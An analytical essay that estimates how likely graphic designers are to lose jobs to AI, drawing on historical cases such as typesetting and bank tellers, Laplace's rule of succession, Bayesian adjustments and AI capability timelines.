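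The simplest design work looks more like typesetting after 1985, because some customers who once paid for a basic logo now make their own with AI. More complex jobs look more like design in that period. Designers use the new tools themselves, do more of each project and compete with others who have the same tools.

The effect on the occupation depends on how much of its income came from simple work, which none of these sources measures. A designer who spends one day a week on basic logos and banners can replace that day with other work, but one who does nothing else risks losing the whole job, as typesetters did when desktop publishing arrived in 1985.

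One figure suggests the decline may have accelerated since 2024. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as designers*, a question on a forecasting site, lists a 7.7 percent drop in graphic designers from 2024 to 2025, without giving a source. That would mean about 20,000 fewer designers in one year, a decline nearly as fast as the typesetters'. If the figure comes from the monthly household survey, it is weak evidence on its own. That survey reaches only about 90 graphic designers a month, so a 7.7 percent drop would be about seven fewer people in the sample.

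## How the base rate changes with the way cases are counted

Designers have used image generators for about four years, too short a time to show what will happen to their occupation over the next twenty. Forecasters can start from earlier cases, but they have to decide what counts as a bad outcome, which cases to include and when to measure them. Depending on those decisions, the base rate for job loss can range from under 1 percent to 57 percent.

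### Six cases and three tests

The table below shows whether each occupation lost at least half its jobs within 25 years of the technology's arrival, whether the wider field shrank, and whether incumbents lost substantial earnings. The wider field is printing for typesetters and desktop publishers, and design for designers. Incumbents are the people who already did the work when the technology arrived. Their loss is substantial if they earned, on average, at least 10 percent less over the rest of their careers than they otherwise would have.

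| Case | 25-year period | Lost half its jobs | Wider field shrank | Incumbents lost 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositors and the Linotype | 1886–1911 | No | No | Unknown |
| Compositors and phototypesetting | 1962–1987 | Newspapers yes, whole trade probably no | Probably no | Unknown |
| Typesetters and desktop publishing | 1985–2010 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Designers and desktop publishing | 1985–2010 | No | No | Unknown |
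| Desktop publishers and easier software | 1996–2021 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Designers and contests | 2008–2033 | Not so far | Not so far | No |

Several of these answers depend on which workers are counted. The Linotype counts as a no because the number of skilled typesetters rose nationally, but at a single newspaper the answer could be yes. The Age in Melbourne immediately cut employment from 120 to 44 when it introduced the machines during the 1890s depression, according to the city's Old Treasury Building museum.

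Phototypesetting emptied newspaper composing rooms, but the United States still had 96,000 typesetters in 1986, compared with at least 100,000 hand compositors and typesetters around 1950. The earlier figure may leave out people who ran typesetting machines, but the trade would have halved only if more than 90,000 of them were left out.

Printing after 1985 can be counted more safely as a case where employment fell, even without a figure for that year. The industry employed about 809,000 people in 2000 and 479,000 in 2011. If employment had been as low in 1985 as in 2011, it would have had to grow by more than two thirds by 2000, but the number of press operators fell slightly over roughly those years.

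The 25-year period for design contests does not end until 2033. Contests still count as a "no" for incumbents' earnings because, even under generous assumptions, they took less than 4 percent of American designers' income.

The rest of the last column is unknown because the available figures cover jobs and wages but don't track what happened to the workers. Desktop publishers' median pay held steady while most of their jobs disappeared, so we can't infer the workers' outcomes from pay figures.

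### What six cases can support

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a few past cases into a probability for the next one. If k of n cases had some outcome, the rule gives the next case a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case with the outcome and one without it, so two losses in two cases give an estimate of 3/4 instead of certainty. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that, before seeing them, the forecaster considered every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely.

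| Outcome and way of counting | Cases | Cases with the outcome | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost half its jobs, phototypesetting counted as yes | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Lost half its jobs, phototypesetting counted as no | 6 | 2 | 38% |
| Lost half its jobs, phototypesetting yes, contests left out | 5 | 3 | 57% |
| Occupation disappeared completely | 6 | 0 | 13% |
| Wider field shrank | 6 | 2 | 38% |
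| Wider field shrank, contests left out | 5 | 2 | 43% |
| Incumbents lost 10% or more, every unknown counted as no | 6 | 0 | 13% |
| Incumbents lost 10% or more, every unknown counted as yes | 6 | 5 | 75% |

Each probability is also much less certain than it looks. With three losses in six cases, the rule gives 50 percent, but under the same assumptions there is a 90 percent chance that the underlying rate is between 23 and 77 percent. With 30 losses in 60 cases, the rule would still give 50 percent, but the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

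The result for the wider field changes again if it covers everyone who designs or prepares pages but not the people who print them. The broad category of designers grew by more than typesetting and desktop publishing lost, so none of the six cases would count as a shrinking field and the probability would drop to 13 percent. But that category includes florists, who don't design pages. The number of graphic designers, desktop publishers and prepress workers fell 14 percent, from about 345,000 around 2010 to 295,000 in the latest counts. Adding the 128,900 web and interface designers of 2024 would turn the drop into growth, though some of them would have counted as web developers in 2010.

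### Cases that are not independent

After 1985, designers took over work that typesetters lost, so the two cases come from one event. Any technology that moves work from one occupation to another tends to add one loss and one survival to the list, which pulls the base rate toward 50 percent regardless of how the technology affects the total number of jobs.

Phototypesetting, desktop publishing and the decline of the desktop publisher overlap in a different way. In all three, computers let someone else do a typesetting specialist's work, and some of the same people may have lost out more than once. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

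n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent cases. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the three typesetting cases are worth 1.5.

A stricter count would treat those three as one long case, the two design cases as another and the Linotype as a third. One of the resulting three cases ends in severe job loss, so the rule of succession gives 2/5, or 40 percent. That is close to the earlier results, but the 90 percent range runs from 10 to 75 percent. With a range that wide, a forecaster who already has a strong opinion about AI could keep it nearly unchanged.

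### Bank tellers and the date of measurement

The cash machine is probably the best-known example of automation that did not destroy an occupation, though whether the example holds depends on which years are compared.

| Years | Tellers at the start | Tellers at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2010 | Just under 300,000 | About 600,000 | Roughly doubled |
| 1980–2010 | 500,000 | About 550,000 | Up 10% |
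| 1983–1993 | Not given | Not given | Down more than a third |
| 1980–2025 | 500,000 | 339,200 | Down 32% |
| 2010–2025 | About 550,000 | 339,200 | Down 38% |

*Automated Teller Machine*, by the University of Michigan's Ford School, is the source for the long rise from 1970. The figures for 1980 and 2010 come from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016), which also reports that tellers' share of American employment fell while their number grew. The 2025 count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The sources do not agree exactly and give two different figures for 2010.

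Someone who checked in 1993 would have concluded that the fears about bank tellers' jobs were right. American banks had shed almost 180,000 tellers in ten years, according to *Moths to the Flame*, a 1990s book about computers. At that rate, the occupation would have lost over 60 percent of its jobs in 25 years.

But cash machines were probably not the main cause. Bessen points out that bank employment surged until the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, and then fell during the savings and loan crisis, when many American lenders failed. Most of the machines also came later. *Moths to the Flame* counts 85,000, and by 2010 there were about 400,000. The number of tellers recovered while banks were installing the rest.

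The later losses came with the shift to mobile banking, which Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates to around 2010. The share of customers who said a branch was their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. The household survey shows the same turning point, with the number of full-time tellers rising from 274,000 in 2000 to 332,000 in 2010, then falling to 240,000 in 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

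If the 25-year period starts with mobile banking in 2010, it ends in 2035, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects there will be 294,500 tellers. That would be 46 percent below MIT's figure for 2010, which makes the answer no, and 51 percent below the Ford School's, which makes it yes. If the number of tellers instead keeps falling at the rate of the past 15 years, about 246,000 will be left in 2035 and the answer will be yes with either figure.

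Desktop publishers are an example of the opposite error. Their number rose slightly between 1996 and 2006, then halved by 2016. An early check can therefore miss a decline or mistake a temporary one for a lasting one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that AI's job losses show up before the jobs it creates, so an early check can also count the losses and miss the gains.

### Which cases people remember

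People who argue about automation mostly cite cases with a good story, which distorts the apparent base rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies caused severe job loss in some occupation, a true rate of 20 percent. If people cite 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, then 12 of the 28 cited cases, or 43 percent, are severe. If they instead cite 4 of the 20 and 48 of the 80, then 4 of the 52 cited cases, or 8 percent, are severe.

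The word "scare" leads to the second kind of error. People seldom use it for a fear that came true, so a list of past scares will consist largely of false alarms. The six cases here are probably skewed the other way. They all come from one line of work, which attracts attention because typesetting, once a trade with a powerful union, nearly vanished.

Other declines rarely come up in arguments about automation. The number of people who wind wire coils for electrical equipment, for example, fell by 78 percent between 1999 and 2018.

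Researchers have avoided this bias both by counting every occupation and by using lists of threatened jobs written before the outcome was known.

### One occupation in 271

The lowest base rate comes from Bessen's finding that automation largely explains the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census. That is 0.4 percent, and the rule of succession gives 2/273, or 0.7 percent.

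The test counts an occupation as eliminated only if machines take over all of it, so prepress work would count as surviving even though it has lost 86 percent of its jobs since 1986. Telephone operators would also count as surviving, although their number on American payrolls fell from 50,820 in 1999 to 5,160 in 2018.

Bessen applies the same strict test to a famous forecast. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations to be fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen observed that machines had not completely taken over any of them. The number of couriers and messengers still fell by 44 percent between 1999 and 2018, though that figure alone doesn't show why.

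The strict test suits Bessen's aim of explaining what technology does to employment. But someone choosing a career needs to know how many jobs will be left, and for them a 90 percent decline is nearly as bad as a complete one.

### How often occupations lose half their jobs

A 2022 review by the Bureau of Labor Statistics is a better match for the 25-year test. Of the 669 occupations it covers from 1999 to 2018, 101 (15 percent) shrank by at least 25 percent per decade. An occupation that kept shrinking by 25 percent per decade would have 49 percent (0.75^2.5) of its jobs left after 25 years, so the review's cutoff is almost the same as losing half in 25 years.

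Those occupations held only 9 percent of the jobs in 1999, because small occupations are more likely to shrink severely. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs, 13 percent of the jobs were in severely declining ones, compared with 5 percent among occupations with more than 250,000. Graphic designers, with about 200,000 people on payrolls, fall between the two groups. Only 21 occupations, with 1 percent of the jobs, lost half or more of their jobs per decade.

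Prepress jobs fell by 73 percent over the 19 years, among the largest declines. Other large declines were in jobs for word processors and typists (80 percent), computer operators (83 percent) and sewing machine operators (66 percent). According to the review, many of the largest losses came from older technologies whose effects took decades, and trade and offshoring may also have contributed.

The Swedish study's results are similar. Thirteen percent of employees worked in declining occupations, and 8 percent of all employees worked in occupations whose decline Edin and colleagues could link to technology. These are shares of workers, not of occupations, and the study's cutoff for decline, a loss of a quarter of jobs in 32 years, is much milder than a loss of half in 25.

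### Jobs that people had said were at risk

The 2022 review also tracks employment in 27 occupations that widely cited writers had used as examples of jobs under threat from robots and AI. From 2008 to 2018, combined employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent for all occupations. Employment of interpreters and translators, an obvious target for machine translation, grew by 49 percent.

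Totals can hide severe losses in individual occupations, so it helps to count them separately. Figures for the decade exist for 26 of the 27, and four of those lost at least a quarter of their jobs:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | Down 11% | Down 51% |
| Computer programmers | Down 3% | Down 41% |
| Surgeons | Up 17% | Down 30% |
| Journalists and news analysts | Down 6% | Down 28% |

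Four in 26 is 15 percent, the same as the rate for all 669 occupations over the longer period. On this evidence, the list was almost no help in predicting which occupations would decline severely. The technologies in the warnings may not have caused even these four declines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall in telemarketing mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and the fall in programming mostly to offshoring. It doubts that robots explain the decline in surgeons.

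The review is seriously limited as evidence about AI in 2026 because its data end in 2018 and its projections start from 2019, before ChatGPT and image generators. It shows that people either named the wrong jobs or named the right ones too early, but we can't tell which from its data.

It also concludes that the 2008–2018 projections give no reason to think the Bureau systematically underestimates job losses. That is fair for the group as a whole, where the Bureau projected growth of 7.8 percent and actual growth was 7.5 percent. But the Bureau underestimated all four of the severe declines, as it did with desktop publishers. These four misses do not prove a general bias, because any cautious forecast looks bad when judged only on the worst declines. They do show that a projection of mild decline does not reliably rule out a severe one.

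### What average growth leaves out

Bessen's estimates of how computers affected employment are the most optimistic of the broad results. Unlike the others, they measure average growth in occupations between 1980 and 2013.

At the average level of computer use, which was 42 percent of workers, the extra growth was 1.7 percent a year, or 0.45 percent after allowing for work that moved between occupations. The 1.7 percent figure adjusts for how easily employers could move the work abroad, and without that adjustment it is 1.06 percent. The lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where few workers used computers, had a net loss of 0.43 percent a year.

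| Estimate | Effect per year | Effect over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation's own computer use | Up 1.7% | Up 52% |
| After work moves between occupations | Up 0.45% | Up 12% |
| The same, for low-wage occupations | Down 0.43% | Down 10% |

Employers may have been more likely to buy computers for occupations that were already growing faster. Bessen checked this by comparing one decade with the next, and found that computer use predicted later growth but growth did not predict later computer use. That makes computers a more plausible cause, but something else could still have favored the same occupations.

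A positive average is also little help in estimating how many occupations suffered severe losses. Suppose ten occupations are the same size. If nine grow by 20 percent and the tenth shrinks by 80 percent, total employment rises by 10 percent. Bessen's estimates are therefore useful for forecasting total employment, but they can't provide a base rate for the collapse of an occupation.

### A range for each outcome

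For an occupation whose main tasks a new technology can do, the chance of losing half its jobs within 25 years is probably between 15 and 50 percent. The lower figure comes from all 669 occupations. It may be too low because most of them never faced such a technology, but this is less clear because some of their declines also had other causes. The upper figure comes from the six cases and is probably too high, because typesetting dominates those cases. A forecaster who leaves out contests could defend 57 percent, but that figure depends on a single choice about five cases.

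For the wider field, the six cases give a base rate between 13 and 43 percent, depending mainly on whether printing and design count as separate fields. Bessen divided American employment into five major occupational groups and found that only manufacturing had lost jobs over three decades. Under the rule of succession, one in five gives 2/7, or 29 percent, which is within that range. These groups are much larger than printing or design, and smaller fields shrink more easily, so the upper half of the range should get at least as much weight as the lower half.

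Incumbents' earnings need a different approach, because five unknowns allow almost any answer. In the Swedish study, workers lost an average of 5 to 7 percent of their earnings when technology had replaced nearly all of their occupation's tasks. If no occupation's workers gained, an average loss of 7 percent means that at most 70 percent of the workers were in occupations that lost 10 percent or more. Multiplying this by 50 percent, the highest chance of severe job loss, gives an upper limit of 35 percent. The lower limit is close to zero, because every occupation could have lost 7 percent, with none losing 10.

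| Outcome | Range |
|---|---|
| The occupation loses at least half its jobs within 25 years | 15–50% |
| The wider field shrinks | 13–43% |
| Incumbents lose at least 10% of their earnings on average | Near 0–35% |

The last range assumes that the decline is about as gradual as those in Sweden and that earnings fall sharply only where jobs disappear. A sudden decline, or a collapse in freelance rates that leaves the number of designers unchanged, could raise the figure above 35 percent. The figure should also be higher for the lowest-paid third of workers, whose average losses in declining Swedish occupations were 8 to 11 percent, a range that includes the threshold.

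## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Applying a base rate of 15 to 50 percent for severe job loss assumes that AI is a typical technology by past standards. Whether it is depends on six conditions that affected how workers fared in the past, including who operates the tool and where displaced workers can go.

The conditions apply differently to junior and senior designers. Junior production designers mostly turn other people's ideas into finished files. They resize an advertisement for twelve formats, lay out a brochure from a template or draw the fifth version of a simple logo. Senior designers spend more of their time working out what a client needs, choosing between ideas and taking responsibility for the result. Many jobs combine both kinds of work, and the official statistics do not separate them.

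### Who operates the tool

The Linotype needed a trained compositor at the keyboard, so compositors kept the work. Reporters could use the newspaper terminals of the 1970s, designers could use PageMaker, and eventually almost anyone in an office could lay out a page. Each time a new tool let people outside a trade do its main task, the specialists lost most of that work.

Designers and clients can both use AI tools. D&AD, a British organization that gives awards for design and advertising, points out that clients now have the same tools as their creative partners and asks who needs whom. A client who can change a picture by typing a sentence doesn't have to wait a day for the designer, much as designers stopped waiting for the typesetter after 1985.

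The third possible operator is a software agent, a program that carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. None of the earlier technologies worked for long without a human operator. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market made up entirely of these agents, which bid for jobs, earned reputations and could skip a round of bidding to train. Unlike people, the agents could take several jobs at once and had no minimum wage. When every job needed the same skill, a few agents took most of the work, and the Gini coefficient was 0.70. The coefficient is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant gets everything. With 64 kinds of job, it fell to 0.24. Agents that could see earlier winning prices undercut one another and trained less.

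The simulation had no human workers, so it cannot show how many designers a market like this would displace. It does suggest that agents would compete hardest over standardized jobs, and resizing banners is among the most standardized design work. This condition should raise a forecast of job loss for junior production designers. It should lower the forecast for senior designers, who are often the ones using the tool, though by less than it did for compositors in 1890.

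### How much of the job the tool covers

PageMaker took over typesetting and paste-up, but a person still had to decide what the page should look like. An image generator supplies a concept and a finished picture in one step. The work left to people is mainly finding out what the client needs, judging the results and taking responsibility for them.

People disagree about how much that is worth. D&AD's 2026 report on AI draws on 197 conversations with creative leaders in 30 countries and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. According to AdNews' *AI is faster and cheaper but still produces average creative* (2026), the report concludes that AI makes creative work faster and cheaper but gives average results when people use it as a shortcut. Creative leaders have a reason to rate their own judgment highly, because they make their living from it. Shutterstock Studios, an image company,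 also sponsored the report. And average work is good enough for many buyers, such as a restaurant that needs a takeout menu.

May (2026), in *Design roles are changing*, describes a shift already under way from creating designs to finishing them. Bowler (2026), in *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?*, reports that some agency leaders say there may be fewer junior roles but that the remaining ones involve different work. So far AI has automated only part of design work, but that part takes up more of a junior's week than of a senior's.

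Suppose production takes up 30 hours of a junior designer's 40-hour week and 10 hours of a senior's, and AI cuts production time by 80 percent. The junior's week of work then takes 16 hours and the senior's 32, so productivity rises by a factor of 2.5 for the junior and 1.25 for the senior. In the simple model of productivity and employment, with an elasticity of 0.5, junior jobs fall by 37 percent and senior jobs by 11 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, junior jobs grow by 58 percent and senior jobs by 12 percent. But juniors would gain that much only if they got the additional work, which clients or senior designers could do with AI instead.

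### Whether the tool keeps improving

Desktop publishing software took about twenty years to go from a specialist's program to one a new employee could learn in a month. AI is improving faster, at least on the tasks researchers can measure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the leading model in January had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the leading models could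 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that week also refers to a 50 percent success rate, AI reached the top of Cotra's range, about 40 hours, more than a month before the end of the year.

AI's rate of improvement is better established than its level of ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "a week" might mean two days or more than two weeks. METR's own November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities in its title as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

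AI improves more slowly on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason for the slower progress is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

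Design falls partly on each side of that line. No program can verify that a logo is good, but a client can reject a bad one in seconds. A shop owner can therefore ask for fifty logos and keep one, so a 2 percent success rate is tolerable. But a company planning a national rebranding cannot try out fifty identities on the public. Continued improvement in AI should raise the forecast for both groups, because by the 2040s AI could also be able to do the part of the work that now protects senior designers.

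### How fast it spreads

Printers took 18 years to install about 7,500 Linotypes in the United States and Canada, and *The New York Times* took 14 years to go from its first plan for computer typesetting to its last hot-metal issue. Anyone with a phone or a computer can start using an image generator the day they decide to.

Professional use of AI is growing quickly from a fairly low level. The share of D&AD award entries that declared some use of AI more than doubled in a year, to 27.6 percent in 2026, according to Stash. Generative AI appeared in 56.2 percent of the entries that declared AI use, or about 16 percent of all entries. Most entries were apparently made without image generators, four years after those tools spread. However, some entrants probably used AI without saying so, and award entries are not typical of everyday design.

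The speed of adoption matters most for people already in the occupation. If 2.5 percent of designers retire each year and no one new is hired, retirement could absorb a 50 percent decline in jobs over 20 years, but only a 20 percent decline over eight. Faster adoption therefore slightly raises the chance of severe job loss within 25 years, and it raises the expected loss of earnings somewhat more.

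### Whether demand for design can still grow

Growing demand helped compositors when newspapers added pages and designers when businesses began to want websites. The most favorable figure for AI comes from Adobe, which sells design software. Its report *The Future of Creative Work* says that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026. Not every posting leads to a hire, seven months is a short period, and some of the increase may be seasonal. But the increase is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in demand.

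Nobody has published a usable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for design, so it is unclear whether total spending on design rises when its price falls. A new market for design could also appear, as one did with the web. But in 1995 people had to build nearly all websites because desktop publishing software could not, whereas if AI creates demand for some new kind of design, it can probably do part of that work too. The possibility of a new market and AI's ability to do some of its work roughly offset each other, so this condition gives little reason to move a forecast in either direction.

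### Where displaced designers can go

The Swedish workers whose occupations declined lost little on average, partly because most of them could move to occupations that were not declining. Designers would most naturally move to interface design, video, writing or programming, but AI affects all of these. Some freelancers gained by moving into programming in 2023, when AI tools were much weaker.

Freelancers may also find it harder to build the skills they would need. They learn mainly through paid work, as Rajpal points out, and someone who spends the day correcting machine drafts gets little practice producing original work. Rajpal also cites experiments in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought the worker had made less effort. A designer who uses AI to enter a new field may therefore earn less there than earlier entrants did.

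This condition matters more for forecasts of earnings than of jobs, because designers who can't find better work may stay and accept lower fees. Nobody seems to have tracked what displaced designers did next, so any estimate of the size of this effect is a guess.

### The case for the comparison

Up to 2026, AI's effect on design work broadly followed the pattern set by desktop publishing. The cheapest and simplest jobs went first, as menus and price lists had after desktop publishing, and designers with broader skills moved toward more complex work. The pattern is less reliable as a prediction, because what counts as simple work changes as the tools improve.

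The second argument is that clients will continue to need someone to judge the work and answer for it. If a packaging design breaks a labeling rule or resembles a competitor's trademark, the client wants a person or firm to hold responsible, and a software subscription doesn't adequately meet that need. AI companies still rely on people for judgment in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

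But one person can judge the output of many tools, so we cannot infer from the need for judgment how many designers will have jobs. That need also protects only people who have learned to judge, usually by doing junior work. D&AD (2026) asks where the next generation of creative leaders will come from if junior jobs keep disappearing.

As a rough estimate, if designers spend 30 years in senior roles and retire at an even rate, 3.3 percent of them leave each year. If only half as many juniors moved up to replace them, the number of seniors would fall by about 1.7 percent of its original level a year, or 35 percent between 2026 and 2047, even with unchanged demand. The actual fall would be smaller, since today's juniors are still moving up. The shortage would also raise the remaining seniors' pay, and employers would presumably respond by training more people.

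The third argument is about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society transforms. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will see little benefit until clinical trials also get faster. A large company that buys design has similar obstacles on a smaller scale, such as brand rules, legal review, supplier contracts and managers who want to be consulted.

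This is the best of the three arguments, but it helps designers less than it would help nurses or pilots. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds that adoption lags furthest behind invention where safety is at stake. A flyer doesn't need a regulator's approval, and small businesses, which buy many of the simple design jobs, have few procedures to change.

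Organizations' slowness to change also did not protect the typesetters. Their customers switched suppliers, or stopped needing one, without waiting for the typesetting shops to reorganize. The base rate covers 25 years, so even if a delay like the one in New York's newspapers postponed most of the losses by about ten years, fifteen years would remain for them to happen.

### The case against the comparison

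Every earlier technology in this history automated production and left the ideas to people. Someone had to write an article before a Linotype operator could set it, and someone had to design a page before anyone could lay it out in PageMaker. Workers who lost production tasks could try to move into the work that machines didn't do. Current models can produce both the concept and the finished file, and agents can connect the steps in between. If that continues, workers will have no obvious part of the job left to move to, and a base rate of job loss taken from production tools will be too low.

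The available tests give only a partial answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 percent for checking on training runs but only about 25 percent for complex programming of the systems that run finished models. Kapoor and colleagues also gave agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

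AI's performance in real work also lags behind the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, even a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of only 18 months, and a 41-fold gap to about 19. The gap is a strong argument for slower change only if it keeps widening. Naam finds that it is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

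All of these tests concern research and programming, where a wrong result can waste weeks. They are weaker evidence about design for customers who want something acceptable the same day. The objection to the comparison is therefore strong for simple commercial work. For work that depends on understanding a particular client, the objection is still a prediction about future models.

### Expert timelines and the trend line

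A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in the summer of 2028. If it only tripled each year, roughly the pace before 2024, that would take until the middle of 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting essay, expects some slowing of this kind but says the current pace still suggests a median of about three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work.

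Most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI strictly. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it comes by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

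The trend line and the panel's forecast are thus about twenty years apart, partly because they are about different things. An AI could complete a year-long programming project and still fail the panel's test because it was a poor art director. The experts also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

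Forecasters like these have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve before. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

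Those misses are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but neither 2028 nor 2050 is a forecast of when design jobs will end. Half of all design jobs could disappear long before AI surpasses professionals in every occupation, since typesetting declined without any AI. Those jobs could also last for some years after such a system arrives if clients were slow to adopt it. The panel's dates are most useful for the 25-year window, which runs from the arrival of image generators in 2022 to 2047. The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by then (0.8 × 0.5).

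### Adjusting the base rate for two groups of designers

For both groups of designers, the calculation starts from a 30 percent chance that an occupation loses at least half its jobs within 25 years, near the middle of the 15 to 50 percent range. It then follows Bayes's rule, multiplying the odds of such a severe decline by a ratio for each piece of evidence.

Past cases can supply only one of the ratios. Five of them involved a machine or software. Outsiders could do the trade's main task in three (newspaper phototypesetting, typesetting after 1985 and desktop publishers) but not in the other two (the Linotype and designers after 1985). If all three count as severe, the rule of succession estimates that outsiders can do the main task in 4/5 of severe cases and 1/4 of the others, a ratio of 3.2. If phototypesetting counts as mild, the shares are 3/4 and 2/5, and the ratio is 1.9. The table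 uses 2.5 for juniors. For seniors it uses 0.6, because outsiders can do some of their work but not yet most of it. The ratio for each group also covers how much of the job the tool does, because these few cases cannot separate the two conditions.

The other ratios are judgments, including one based on hiring data. May (2026) reports in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* that the number of British agency staff aged 25 and under fell by 19.2 percent in a year, and that more than half of agencies had slowed or paused entry-level hiring. In the United States, the share of advertising and public relations jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 dropped from 10.5 to 6.5 percent. These figures include many people who are not designers, and a weak advertising market could produce the same pattern, so their ratio is only 1.3.

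| Evidence | Junior production designers | Senior designers |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the tool and how much it covers | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Fast improvement | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fast spread | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Demand for design | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moves to other occupations | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decline in entry-level hiring | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All ratios multiplied | 5.85 | 0.99 |

Multiplying odds of 30 to 70 by 5.85 gives 175.5 to 70 for juniors, a probability of 71 percent. For seniors the odds hardly change and the probability stays at 30 percent, because fast improvement offsets the advantage of operating the tool themselves. The starting point matters a great deal:

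| Starting base rate | Junior production designers | Senior designers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 51% | 15% |
| 30% | 71% | 30% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% |

The 71 percent estimate for junior production designers is probably somewhat too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but tools that improve quickly also spread quickly, and both make employers less willing to hire beginners. The estimate also counts the typesetting cases twice, in the base rate and in the first ratio. Halving the weight of the evidence, measured in log odds, would lower the combined ratio from 5.85 to its square root, 2.4, and the probability from 71 to 51 percent. A reasonable forecast is 50 to 70 percent.

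The panel's timelines provide a separate check on the senior figure. They put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 40 percent. If senior design jobs would halve by then in 60 percent of futures with AGI and 20 percent of those without it, the overall chance of halving is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36 percent. Raising the 60 percent to 90 would make it 48 percent. A forecast of about a third seems reasonable for senior designers, with more room for error above it than below.

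These forecasts are about the number of jobs, so the junior figure is not the risk to someone who holds a junior job in 2026. A junior designer who is 23 now will be 44 in 2047 and will have moved up or left design long before then.
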